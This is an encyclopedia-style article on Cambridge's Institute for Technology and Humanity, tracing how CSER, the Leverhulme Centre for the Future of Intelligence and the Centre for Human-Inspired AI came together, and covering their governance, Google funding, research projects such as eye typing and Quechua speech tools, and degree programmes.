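# The Centre for Human-Inspired AI within Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity

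## Three separate Cambridge centres, 2012 to 2023

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) is a research and teaching institute of the University of Cambridge. It belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, one of the university's six groups of faculties and departments. The university launched it in November 2023 to bring together three existing research centres: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which its founders proposed in 2012; the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in 2016; and the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), which dates from 2022.

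### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER had three founders: Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who helped found Skype. The University of Cambridge announced their proposal on 25 November 2012. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, traced the idea to a taxi ride in the summer of 2011, when Tallinn put his chance of dying in an AI-related accident as high as his chance of dying of heart disease or cancer. Price already knew Rees, who had been giving similar warnings about biotechnology, and brought the two men together.

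The founders wanted to know which technologies might destroy humanity and what anyone could do about it beforehand. Price used "existential risk" to mean, roughly, a catastrophic risk to the species from human technology. Asteroids and volcanoes could also end humanity, but scientists had studied them comparatively well, and Price thought they were the smaller danger. CSER later used a wider definition. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then its executive director, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation in an interview that an existential risk was one that might wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, such as an asteroid strike. The centre still concentrated on new technologies and on the damage that people do to the planet.

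AI was on a list with biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, but it was the item that had brought Price in. He argued that the level and shape of human intelligence are accidents of biology, because a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on something like 1,000 calories a day. Yet that intelligence accounts for human dominance over other species. He thought technology was likely at some point to get round the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by producing machines of comparable power, and that what had kept humans in control of their surroundings would then no longer be fixed. Price did not say when this would happen or estimate the danger, and he had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn was in the taxi. But he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humans would come through such a change in good shape, so he thought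 it sensible to study it in advance, much as people wear seat belts on journeys that will probably end safely.

In 2012 CSER, a centre for the study of engineered viruses and thinking machines, was still a plan, without premises or long-term funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh described its first months in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a post for readers who already cared about existential risk. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and a seed donation from Tallinn bought out part of his time so that he could also manage CSER. The donation, whose size the post does not give, also paid for lectures, workshops and fundraising. CSER made its first large grant application in January 2013, asking the European Research Council to fund a five-year research programme. The Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) hosted CSER within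 the university and gave it logistical support.

### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

CFI grew out of CSER. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped develop a proposal at CSER and CRASSH. On 3 December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced that the proposal had won a ten-year grant of £10 million. Its length gave CFI a security that CSER had lacked at its start. Price became director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning, became his deputy. Cambridge led the project with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. CFI opened in October 2016.

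CFI had a wider scope than CSER, covering both the opportunities and the dangers of AI, in the near and distant future. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the safe long-term development of AI would remain at the core, but that CFI would look beyond catastrophe and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to nearer problems such as lethal autonomous weapons. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* listed the first projects, which included the regulation of such weapons, the different kinds of intelligence, and the value alignment problem (how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want). The list does not name fairness or privacy, which are now staple subjects of AI ethics, though a project on "policy and responsible innovation" could have covered them.

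CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) described CFI as a stand-alone centre that would collaborate extensively with CSER. CRASSH also supported CFI. The Global Humanities Initiative's *University of Cambridge* page lists both centres as parts of the School of Arts and Humanities, so CFI was already in the School that would later house ITH.

### Shared people and the argument of 2019

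At first, the collaboration depended on a few people who worked for both centres. Price co-founded CSER and directed CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER, helped set up CFI, and later became director of AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of the two centres on the long-term effects of AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also made the intellectual case for working together. At the time, researchers on the effects of AI tended to fall into two camps. One studied immediate or imminent problems, such as threats to privacy and algorithmic bias, in which a system treats some groups of people worse than others. The other studied less certain and more distant problems, above all the possibility of AI with broadly superhuman abilities. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called this division a mistake. Stephen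 Cave worked at CFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh still headed CSER, so the comment was a collaboration between the two centres.

They argue that people who worry about the distant future should attend to present problems, because the policies, research directions and collaborations formed around those problems could significantly affect what happens later. People who work on present problems, in turn, could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Ó hÉigeartaigh's interview illustrates the connection. A system that recommends loans may learn from past decisions that lenders more often approved white, middle-class applicants, and so perpetuate an old inequality. A far more capable system might reach a worthwhile goal by means that nobody anticipated. In both cases the designers meant well and the harm came from something they had not specified, which is some reason to think that the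 two camps share a problem.

The second half of the argument is less secure than the first. The first assumes only that early choices about a technology constrain later ones, while the second depends on the forecasts being good enough to plan by. Neither half addresses the fact that researchers with every reason to read one another's work may still compete for the same grants and ministers' time. *Bridging the gap*, a later paper on AI policy, approached the matter from this practical side. It borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on their reasons for it. For example, someone worried about bias and someone worried about extinction could both support a rule on testing AI systems without settling their deeper dispute.

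### The Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence

CHIA was founded in 2022, a decade after CSER, to build AI as well as study it. The university announced the centre on 12 July 2022 in *Cambridge research centre puts people at the heart of AI* (2022). CHIA's *Official launch event* (2023) describes a public celebration on 8 February 2023 with speeches, a panel and a poster session. Either date can be called CHIA's launch, because the university had already used the word "launches" in July 2022.

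"Human-inspired" has two meanings in the centre's early statements, one about what goes into the technology and the other about whom it is for. According to CHIA's *About Us*, AI "will need to become more human" before it can help with poverty, pandemics or natural disasters in the ways people hope. The next generation of AI would therefore combine machine intelligence with what the humanities and the social, cognitive, brain, biomedical and environmental sciences have learned about human life. On the second meaning, Anna Korhonen, CHIA's director, told Brierley in *Cambridge research centre puts people at the heart of AI* that the goal was to put humans at the centre of every stage of AI development, from basic research to application, commercialisation and policymaking. CHIA's founding statement joins the two meanings in its claim that AI must better understand human intelligence, values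 and needs if it is to truly benefit people.

Technology modelled on people does not always serve them. An engineer might model a robot closely on human cognition and still produce a machine that no patient wants nearby, while a very good tool for disabled users might not draw on any theory of the mind. CHIA was founded on the idea that knowledge of people leads to technology that serves them. The idea is plausible, but the early statements contain no argument for it. The posters at the 2023 event are more concrete examples of what "human-inspired" covered. CHIA highlighted work on trustworthy AI medical devices, the "green-tuning" of large language models, and eye typing, which lets people write by moving their eyes.

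CHIA's approach also contrasts with that of the older centres. Speaking as head of CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh compared general AI to flight. He said that engineers took some principles from birds but that aeroplanes do not fly as birds do, and that a general AI might be more alien than any intelligence people have met. His view is compatible with CHIA's, because he was describing what AI may turn out to be, while CHIA was describing what it ought to become. But the two views lead to different work. Anyone who expects an alien intelligence will want to anticipate its behaviour and prepare institutions for it, whereas CHIA's founders wanted to change the design.

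The centre's leaders worked in fields that fit that ambition. Korhonen is a professor of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. She studied linguistics in Helsinki and Reading before taking a doctorate in computer science at Cambridge, according to Academia Europaea's *Anna Korhonen*. Her co-directors were Per Ola Kristensson, Professor of Interactive Systems Engineering, and John Suckling, Director of Research in Psychiatric Neuroimaging. The associate directors came from psychology and education, robotics, and child psychiatry.

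CHIA also had a steering committee of 36 people. Many were computer scientists or engineers, and the others included economists, lawyers, psychologists, biologists, a sociologist, a statistician and two specialists in music. The university's announcement had listed philosophy among CHIA's disciplines, but nobody on the early list of leaders and committee members held a post with philosophy in its title. By contrast, CSER had a philosopher among its founders, and CFI had one as its first director.

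### Google's grant to CHIA

In October 2023 Google became CHIA's first funding partner. Korhonen's faculty reported the news on 10 October in *Centre for Human Inspired Artificial Intelligence Announces Funding Partnership with Google* (2023). The University of Cambridge's own announcement, *Cambridge and Google partner to facilitate AI research*, dated 17 October, covered both a grant to CHIA and a separate multi-year research agreement between Google and the whole university, on subjects including climate, sustainability, and AI ethics and safety. The grant was "unrestricted", meaning that Google did not tie it to a particular project. It was helping to pay for research on subjects including responsible AI, robotics, healthcare and climate change, and for doctoral places for students from under-represented groups. Google's money also supported Aleesha Hamid, a doctoral student in engineering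 at CHIA, who works on technology for people with motor disabilities and whose cousin communicates through such technology after a brain injury.

The university did not publish the amount, and neither ITPro's *Google and the University of Cambridge deal looks to pioneer responsible AI* nor Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, gave a figure. Varsity counted a postdoctoral fellowship as part of the collaboration. The university describes the fellowship as part of the more general support Cambridge received from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, along with scholarships and an endowed professorship of machine learning. The fellowship does not seem to have come out of CHIA's grant.

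Google's funding of a centre that studies responsible AI raises a question about the centre's independence. Varsity came close to raising it by describing the deal alongside a protest on 1 November 2023, when AI safety campaigners interrupted a talk at the Cambridge Union by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. But the campaigners were targeting OpenAI, and Varsity quoted no critic of the Google grant, so Korhonen had no specific objection to answer. She said that partnerships between universities and industry would remain vital to human-inspired AI, and that Google had been with CHIA from the start. The terms of the grant partly address the concern, since Google could not use an unrestricted gift to choose individual projects. But a centre that hopes for a second grant still has some reason not to displease Google.

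Ghahramani, CFI's first deputy director, led the company's expanded partnership with the university as a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, while also a Cambridge professor. Eight months earlier, he had spoken at CHIA's launch event on a panel about partnerships between universities and companies, with speakers from Microsoft Research and the drug company GSK.

### CHIA's place in the university before ITH

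When CHIA joined ITH in November 2023, CHIA's *Launch of the Institute for Technology and Humanity* reported that the centre had "moved homes" within the university. CHIA did not name its previous home, but it had probably belonged to no single School. Mark Girolami, an engineer on its steering committee, had called it a "University-wide Centre" at its founding, and its researchers come from all six Schools, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), University of Cambridge*, an entry in a national directory. The directory also lists CHIA at the Old Schools, the seat of the university's central administration, and ITH at a different address in Mill Lane. The current version of the entry dates from July 2026, so the address may be left over from CHIA's first years or may mean very little. If CHIA did begin under the central university,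 joining ITH brought it into the School of Arts and Humanities for the first time, whereas CFI was already there.

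## The institute's creation in November 2023 and how it has been governed

Stephen Cave became ITH's first director when the institute launched on 21 November 2023, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. Cave, a philosopher by training, came from CFI and had co-written the 2019 comment urging researchers on near-term and long-term AI to work together. Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also spoke at the launch, as did Gillian Tett, a Financial Times journalist and the Provost of King's College. Tett thought such a complex mission would need excellent communication and close collaboration between disciplines, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023).

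### The reasons for an institute

Cave argued mainly from history, telling the university's news office that earlier waves of technology had made people richer and more numerous but had also done huge harm. He said the last industrial revolution had fuelled communism, fascism and colonial expansion, and produced the greenhouse gases that now threaten the biosphere. Technology was now changing faster and on a larger scale, he said, yet people in a country like Britain, though used to rapid technical change, still found it hard to imagine their political system or relative peace ending. In BBC News' *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity*, he gave the collapse of democracy and all-out war as examples of what technology could provoke.

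Cave welcomed the British government's AI summit and the European Union's AI Act, but he thought such efforts needed a proper base of research. He argued that regulators with no idea how AI might work in five or ten years could end up writing rules for technology that was already redundant. Deborah Prentice, the university's Vice-Chancellor (chief executive), said the institute's purpose was to ensure that human technologies "do not exceed and overwhelm human capacities and human needs".

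These are good reasons to study technology and society, but the three centres were already doing that separately. The university's case for a single institute depends on another claim in its announcement, that weighing benefits against risks takes history, politics, psychology and ethics as well as a deep understanding of the technology. CFI and CSER already drew on many disciplines, so the claim best supports adding CHIA, with its computer scientists and engineers. The university may also have had a financial motive. By late 2023 CFI was well over halfway through its ten-year Leverhulme grant, so the university had to think about what would support the centre afterwards. Neither Cave nor Prentice mentioned this in the announcement.

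The university placed the institute in the School of Arts and Humanities, although some of its members build robots. University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026), the particulars for a job at CSER, lists ITH among the School's institutions, alongside eight faculties, including Classics, Music and Philosophy, as well as CRASSH and the Language Centre. Together these institutions have 700 staff, 3,500 students and a budget of more than £45 million. The same figures appear in University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024), so they are probably some years old.

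ITH also has links outside the School. At the launch, the university described it as closely tied to ai@cam, a university-wide programme on AI for science and society. For research, the University of Cambridge's *Humanising Our Digital Futures* groups ITH's three centres with Cambridge Digital Humanities, which works on subjects such as digital libraries and the cultural effects of face recognition.

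### Integration, an umbrella and a shared address

Official accounts differ on what the university did to the three centres. In the main announcement, it spoke of "integrating" them and bringing them together "under one banner". Taken literally, integration would mean that ITH sets the research programme, hires the staff and spends the money, while the centres survive as names for its parts. But in the same announcement, Cave spoke of having everything "under one umbrella", which suggests a looser arrangement.

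The Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) told its readers that the institute would be a home for the three centres "as they continue work in their respective areas" and a "useful umbrella structure" for collaborating where opportunities arose. On this description, each centre keeps its own programme and can decline to collaborate. The word "integrating" also appears here, but it refers to the centres' strengths, not the centres themselves. The Institute for Technology and Humanity used the same sentence in its launch notice, so this was not just CHIA's interpretation of the merger.

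The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *About* page currently uses a third wording, describing the institute as "co-locating" the centres and so fostering collaboration. This implies the most independence of the three, because two centres can be in the same place without sharing a budget or a plan. ITH's address is the first level of 16 Mill Lane, in the middle of Cambridge.

The university described the institute as an umbrella from its launch and was still writing of "integrating cross-centre strengths" in April 2026, so the different wordings probably don't show a planned merger giving way to a looser arrangement. More likely, the news office wanted to announce something new, whereas the centres wanted to reassure staff and funders that their work would go on. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence wrote that it had "joined our sister centres", and CSER called itself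 one of the "founding centres", as organisations do when they expect to carry on. Judging by who has since held the posts and raised the money, "umbrella" best describes the arrangement between the three centres.

### From one director to two

Cave was ITH's sole director in November 2023 and now co-directs it with Anna Korhonen, the director of CHIA. The university does not seem to have announced the change, but Academia Europaea's biography of Korhonen, last altered on 30 May 2025, lists her as a co-director, so she had taken up the post by then.

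The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* lists Cave and Korhonen both as co-directors of the institute and as directors of their centres. It lists S. M. Amadae, who heads CSER, as a centre director and a professor, but not as a co-director of the institute. CSER is represented one level below the co-directors. The University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), an advertisement for a new head of CSER, stated that the post would belong to ITH's Executive Management Board and "team of Directors". This is the clearest public evidence that ITH has a governing board. The advertisement does not list the other members or describe what the board can decide.

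Timing may explain why neither of the institute's co-directors comes from CSER. CSER's director left in January 2025, and the next one arrived in March on an initial one-year contract. If the university chose a second co-director around then, CSER had no settled director to put forward. The heads of CHIA and CFI now run the institute, so CSER has less weight than either centre when the centres' interests conflict.

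### The heads of the three centres

Korhonen has been director of CHIA since 2022. Her deputy, Ramit Debnath, became executive director in March 2026 (Centre for Human-Inspired AI, *CHIA Welcomes New Executive Director, Dr Ramit Debnath*, 2026). Debnath is an assistant professor who applies AI and computational social science to climate and sustainability. He supports the centre's strategic priorities and operations and leads interdisciplinary projects and partnerships.

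CFI similarly has two directors. Cave is its academic director, and Rachel Adams, the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, is its executive director. ITH said she would act in that role while Cave served as the institute's co-director. CFI had sought someone for the post in October 2025. According to its *Research professor and executive director*, the post was temporary cover for one year from 1 January 2026, at 60 per cent of full time. If Adams took the job on those terms, her appointment ends at the end of 2026. CFI's request for cover equivalent to three days a week also gives some idea of how much of a centre director's time goes into running the institute.

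The two centres whose heads run ITH now each have a second person managing daily business, though CHIA did not describe Debnath's post as cover for Korhonen.

CSER has changed directors since the launch. Matthew Connelly, a historian, took over in July 2023, four months before ITH opened, and left in January 2025 to become vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia University. The search for his successor shows that joining ITH had done little to secure CSER's future. The university initially offered the job for one year, and wanted the new director to raise funds and lead CSER's efforts to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) explains the reason more fully than the version on the general jobs site. The year was meant to give CSER time to make the case for a permanent director, which depended on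 the success of its new master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience.

Amadae, a political scientist, joined from the University of Helsinki in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She studies nuclear war, collective action and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. CSER had already listed her as a research affiliate in January 2025. The institute's *Professor S. M. Amadae* still listed her as director in June 2026, so the university had presumably extended her appointment beyond the first year or made it permanent.

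### What the centres share

The best evidence of what ITH itself does is the university's advertisement of 29 June 2026 for someone to run the institute's administration. *Institute Manager* (University of Cambridge, 2026) puts the institute's spending at about £6 million a year. The manager oversees budgets and financial planning, recruitment and staff management, space and facilities, health and safety, and communications. The manager also supports applications for research funding, helps manage the resulting grants, and services the institute's committees. The advertisement does not name the committees or break down the £6 million by centre. It is also unclear whether the sum includes research grants, so it cannot safely be compared with the School's £45 million.

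The institute's manager, who looks after its money, works closely with the two academics who co-direct it but reports to the Deputy Secretary of the School of Arts and Humanities. The School is also involved in hiring. Applicants for posts at CSER, CFI and CHIA send questions about the hiring process to the School's human resources team and questions about the work to the relevant centre.

The manager's contract is permanent, unlike the director posts that CSER and CFI advertised, but more than one person has held the job. Rachel Burgess, who trained as a management accountant and had worked in several administrative roles across the School, was institute manager by January 2025. By August 2026 Alison Cook was interim manager, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Alison Cook*.

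Some of the institute's shared administrators also work for a single centre. A staff list from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk shows that in January 2025 Clare Arnstein was both that centre's co-ordinator and deputy manager of the whole institute. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge advertised a similar double role in *Postgraduate Programme Coordinator (Full Time or Part Time, Fixed Term)* (2026). The coordinator would work at CHIA and run its postgraduate administration, but would also oversee postgraduate programmes across ITH and train the administrators who looked after them. Such posts give the centres a practical reason to deal with one another every week, and make it hard to distinguish the institute's staff from the centres' own.

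### What the centres kept

CSER kept its own advisory board. In January 2025 it had a secretary and 15 members, including two of the centre's founders, Rees and Jaan Tallinn; Connelly, who was to stay on after leaving Cambridge; and his deputy, Jessica Bland. Neither Cave nor Korhonen was a member. An advisory board may have no formal power, but it gives CSER a group of senior people who have an interest in its survival and no duty to ITH as a whole.

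Each centre also has its own administrative staff. CHIA has a centre co-ordinator and a postgraduate administrator, according to the May 2026 advertisement, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity lists a co-ordinator and an office administrator for CFI. CFI's executive director works with the heads of its branches at Imperial College London and Berkeley, which are partners of CFI rather than of the institute.

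The centres' independence matters most in fundraising, because a centre that raises its own money can largely choose its own work. CHIA had an unrestricted grant from Google. When Debnath took up his new post, he spoke of working with the centre's "partners, and funders", according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, so CHIA evidently still sees itself as having its own funders. CFI expects its executive director to oversee fundraising and help plan funding strategy. At CSER, the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment is paying for a researcher on environmental risks until September 2028, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*.

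The division between centre and institute extends to individual jobs. When CSER recruited two assistant professors in 2024, it expected them to help with the centre's recruitment, communication and financial planning, and to contribute to ITH's "educational strategy". The centre thus handled its own finances and staffing, while the institute had a say in teaching. Depending on their discipline, the two might also report to another faculty or department.

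### How the centres settle disagreements

The rules that connect these layers are harder to find. Searches of the Cambridge University Reporter, the journal where the university publishes official notices and the reports of its governing bodies, have not turned up a founding decision for ITH or a set of committee rules. The contents list for 29 November, eight days after the launch, has no item on ITH (Cambridge University Reporter, 2023), though the university would probably have taken any formal decision before the launch.

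The institute's website and the university's job advertisements also do not show how the centres settle budgets or disputes. For example, if CSER's grants fell short and it asked for money that CHIA or CFI had brought in, the co-directors might decide, though each heads a centre that could lose funds. The Executive Management Board might decide instead, with CSER's director present, or the School might, since the institute manager already reports to it.

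## How the centres have divided research and teaching, 2023 to 2026

At the institute's launch in November 2023, the University of Cambridge described CHIA as "dedicated to the technical development of AI itself", while CFI and CSER studied how AI and other technologies affect society. Anna Korhonen, CHIA's director, expected the institute to bring the two kinds of work together. She wanted people trained in the humanities and social sciences to help shape AI, which had largely been left to scientists and engineers. Over the next three years CHIA developed technology but also took up questions of ethics and policy that the launch announcement had assigned to the other centres.

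### What CHIA has worked on

CHIA's *Research* lists nine themes. Five are about kinds of AI: fundamentals of human-inspired AI, responsible AI, social and interactive AI (such as chatbots), cognitive AI (machines that learn and reason more as people do) and creative AI. The other four apply AI to health, sustainability, education and global development. Almost any AI research would fit one of these themes, so individual projects are a better guide to what the centre does.

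The university's main example at the launch was Aleesha Hamid's doctoral work on eye typing. A camera follows the user's gaze across an on-screen keyboard, and the software has to tell a glance at a letter from a decision to type it. Most systems make the user stare at each letter for a set period, called the dwell time. If it is too short, the system types letters the user was only looking at, and if it is too long, typing becomes slow and tiring. Hamid (2023), in *How AI can help people with motor disabilities*, put the best systems at about 7 to 20 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for ordinary speech.

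Hamid's supervisor, Per Ola Kristensson, had helped develop a way to avoid the dwell time a decade before CHIA existed. In "dwell-free" typing, the user looks at the letters of a word in turn without stopping, and the software works out the likely words from the path of the gaze, much as a speech recogniser does from sound. In a 2012 experiment, Kristensson and a colleague estimated that people could reach 46 words a minute this way. They had simulated a decoder that never made a mistake, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic everyday speed.

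In *40 Years of Eye Typing*, Hamid and Kristensson (2024) reviewed 119 papers and found that researchers had mostly tested their systems on able-bodied people. Disabled users can be hard to recruit, and long sessions may exhaust them, but able-bodied volunteers are a poor substitute. With one dwell-free system, able-bodied participants typed almost 16 words a minute, while participants with disabilities typed fewer than 8. Hamid and Kristensson also criticised the field's concentration on speed. Someone who depends on eye typing may care as much about fatigue, privacy, or whether the other person in a conversation will wait for an answer.

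Hamid and Kristensson recommended designing the system as a whole, including the user and the people they talk to, instead of improving one component at a time. They suggested modelling a design on a computer before asking disabled people for their time, so that researchers know what to look for. They thought large language models might make typing faster and less tiring, but would also affect users' sense that the words were their own.

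The review is useful, but the university's account of Hamid's work had led readers to expect improved typing software. In *Publications*, Kristensson lists one later paper with Hamid, a short 2026 work on drawing diagrams of complex systems, and no new eye-typing system by her. He and other colleagues published dwell-free typing methods in 2024 for mixed reality, in which a headset overlays computer images on the user's surroundings. Hamid only began her doctorate in 2023, and she started by interviewing people who rely on eye typing, so she may still produce a system. So far, the project is stronger evidence that CHIA consults the people it wants to help than that it has given them a better tool.

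In 2023 Korhonen said that tools such as ChatGPT mainly served major languages and that CHIA was working on how to extend AI to "at least the next one thousand". CHIA has since worked on languages including Puno Quechua, which has about 465,000 speakers. In *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua*, Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues (2026) created the first systematic test of how well speech recognition software transcribes the language, which people can already use. Elwin Huaman is a research engineer at CHIA, and the co-authors include Korhonen and researchers at Stanford and the French institute Inalco.

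The team further trained three existing speech models on Puno Quechua. They also tried continued pre-training, an intermediate stage in which a model learns from more material in the language before it is trained to transcribe it. They released all the data and the adapted models openly, so other developers can build on them.

The shortage of recordings is a large part of the problem. In *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice*, Huaman counted 191.1 hours of speech in 17 Quechua languages on Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers. Only 12 of those hours were in Puno Quechua, and volunteers had checked 77 per cent of them. Huaman also called for attention to "indigenous data sovereignty", the idea that a community should control data about itself and its language.

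This way of working fits CHIA's aim of starting with people's needs. According to CHIA, that was also the theme of Korhonen's closing keynote at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology. But the approach seems unlikely to reach a thousand languages soon, because each community has to record and check its own speech, and some will have fewer speakers and less interest in the project than the Quechua community. A company could cover more languages faster by collecting whatever text and audio it found online, though it would probably serve many of them badly and might not ask permission.

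Umang Bhatt, CHIA's assistant professor in trustworthy AI, co-wrote an article on how to evaluate AI, published in *Science*'s Policy Forum in August 2026. According to CHIA's *News*, the article argues that evaluators should shift their focus from whether AI has human-like intelligence to diversity, how well people and AI work together, and the effects on society. This is slightly awkward for a centre that wants AI to "become more human", unless that means better suited to people rather than more like them. The article also makes a policy argument that CFI could just as easily have produced.

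Other CHIA work in 2026 was also mixed. In March researchers affiliated with the centre published a report calling for new regulations and safety standards for toys that use generative AI, the kind of work that the launch announcement associated with the other two centres. In June CHIA announced a project with local councils to develop AI that would identify risks in social housing earlier, which fits the description of CHIA as a developer of AI.

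### What CFI and CSER have worked on

Dorian Peters, a designer at CFI, studies how technology affects people's wellbeing and their autonomy, or sense of acting by their own choice. At the launch she gave the example of an app that asks for personal information. The designer can demand it, or give the user a good reason to provide it so that the user does not feel tricked. Peters turns a philosophical idea into advice for designers, and she spent two days a week at Imperial College London helping engineers apply such ideas.

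The Cambridge Ethical Design Lab, which is part of ITH and works in Peters's field, uses "participatory" research, in which the people affected by a technology help study or design it. Its subjects include digital wellbeing and the ethics of the parts of a product that users see. Hamid's interviews with eye typists are fairly similar in method and differ mostly in the question they address. Hamid wants to know how a machine could help someone communicate, while Peters wants to know what a product's users are owed.

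Stephen Cave's work at the time of the launch was further from engineering. In November 2023 he published a book-length debate with the American philosopher John Martin Fischer on whether living for ever would be good. Cave argued against it, partly because people might suffer endless boredom and partly because of what extra decades of life could do to schools, careers and the planet. He thought the social consequences were worth working out in advance because rich investors were already funding life extension.

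CSER often studies how the effects of a disaster spread. When ITH opened, its researchers were studying how volcanoes could affect global communications systems. The university did not say which centre was doing this work, but it listed volcanoes among CSER's subjects. An eruption mostly endangers people nearby, but a communications failure could harm people on other continents. Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director, similarly said that even a fairly small nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could fill the air with soot, cool the climate and cause famine around the world.

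The institute also planned a major strand of research on the lessons of Covid-19. Charlotte Hammer, who has since become an assistant professor at CSER, works on health security and the spread of infectious diseases. AI is at most one danger among several in this kind of research, and it can also be a tool. Connelly was considering a project using machine learning to search declassified documents. He wanted to test whether someone could piece together a large secret from millions of small disclosures, because he thought secrecy made it harder to plan for catastrophes.

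### Where the division breaks down

CHIA's responsible AI theme is its clearest overlap with CFI. CHIA describes the aim as building fairness, privacy and security into AI "at the ground level", along with interpretability, the ability to understand how a system reaches its results. Building a fair loan-scoring system is different from asking whether banks should use one at all, but each centre needs some of the other's expertise. An engineer has to choose a definition of fairness before building anything, and a philosopher who knows nothing of the engineering may recommend something that no one can build. CHIA has recruited some of this expertise itself.

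The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new faculty members, two for each centre:

| Centre | New faculty member | Field |
|---|---|---|
| CHIA | Ariel Goldstein | Cognitive science and AI, especially mental processes outside awareness |
| CHIA | Umang Bhatt | Trustworthy AI |
| CFI | Dorian Peters | Ethical design |
| CFI | Lucius Caviola | The social science of AI and the psychology of moral decisions |
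| CSER | Charlotte Hammer | Health security and infectious disease |
| CSER | Alexandru Marcoci | The effects of AI on social and democratic institutions |

The appointments do not closely follow the division made at the launch. Bhatt's background includes AI governance as well as computer science and statistics. Marcoci at CSER and Caviola at CFI both study the effects of AI on society, and it would be hard to tell from their subjects alone which of them worked on existential risk. Three of the six had earlier links with the centre that appointed them. Peters was already an associate director of CFI in 2023, Marcoci had been a senior research associate at CSER, and Hammer had been a CSER affiliate.

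CSER and CFI also both study long-term risk from AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh runs their joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility. By January 2025 CSER listed him among its former staff, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity now lists him as an associate director and programme director at CFI. CSER still works on AI, so a student worried about extinction from AI could reasonably apply to either centre.

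### Shared researchers and joint projects

Several CHIA researchers have ties to the older centres. Jonathan Prunty and Lorenzo Pacchiardi hold research posts at CFI and are affiliated fellows of CHIA. The machine learning researcher Adrian Weller directs a programme at CFI and is also listed among CHIA's senior academics. José Hernández-Orallo is an associate fellow of CHIA and was a research affiliate of CSER in January 2025. John Burden, also an affiliated fellow of CHIA, used to work at CSER.

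These titles do not show how much the researchers do for each centre. A fellow might run a project with CHIA's staff or only attend an occasional seminar. The institute lists 27 academic staff, with 20 under CFI, five under CHIA and two under CSER, and none of them has a post divided between centres. The list leaves out Goldstein, Hammer and Marcoci, so the totals are a poor measure of the centres' sizes.

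A non-exhaustive search found no joint papers, grants or projects between CHIA and either CFI or CSER. People with links to two centres may well have written papers together that neither centre advertised as joint work. But the institute would have reason to publicise a large shared project, since it says it fosters collaboration by putting the centres in one place. CFI and CSER have had a joint programme for years, so the apparent lack of joint work is between CHIA and the other two.

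CHIA's researchers may have closer partners elsewhere, since many hold their main posts in other departments, including engineering, psychology and education. CHIA's *PhD in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* lists 11 main supervisors and 21 possible co-supervisors. Weller is the only one of the 32 whom the institute also lists as a CFI academic. None was on CSER's staff in January 2025, though Hernández-Orallo was an affiliate. A CHIA student is much more likely to find a second supervisor elsewhere in the university than in CFI or CSER.

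### Seven degrees

Each centre runs its own degrees, and here the original division is easier to recognise. The University of Cambridge's *7 course(s) offered in the Institute for Technology and Humanity* describes these programmes:

| Centre | Degree | What students study |
|---|---|---|
| CHIA | MPhil in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence | Technical AI, with its human, ethical and industrial sides |
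| CHIA | PhD in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence | Research in technical AI that draws on other disciplines |
| CFI | MSt in AI Ethics and Society | Problems such as privacy, bias and surveillance, for working professionals |
| CFI | MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms | The ethics and social effects of AI, with training in research |
| CFI | PhD in AI and Society | The ethics, law, politics and governance of AI |
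| CSER | MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience | Large-scale risks, whatever their cause |
| CSER | PhD in Global Risk and Resilience | Research on catastrophic risks, including AI, climate, disease and nuclear war |

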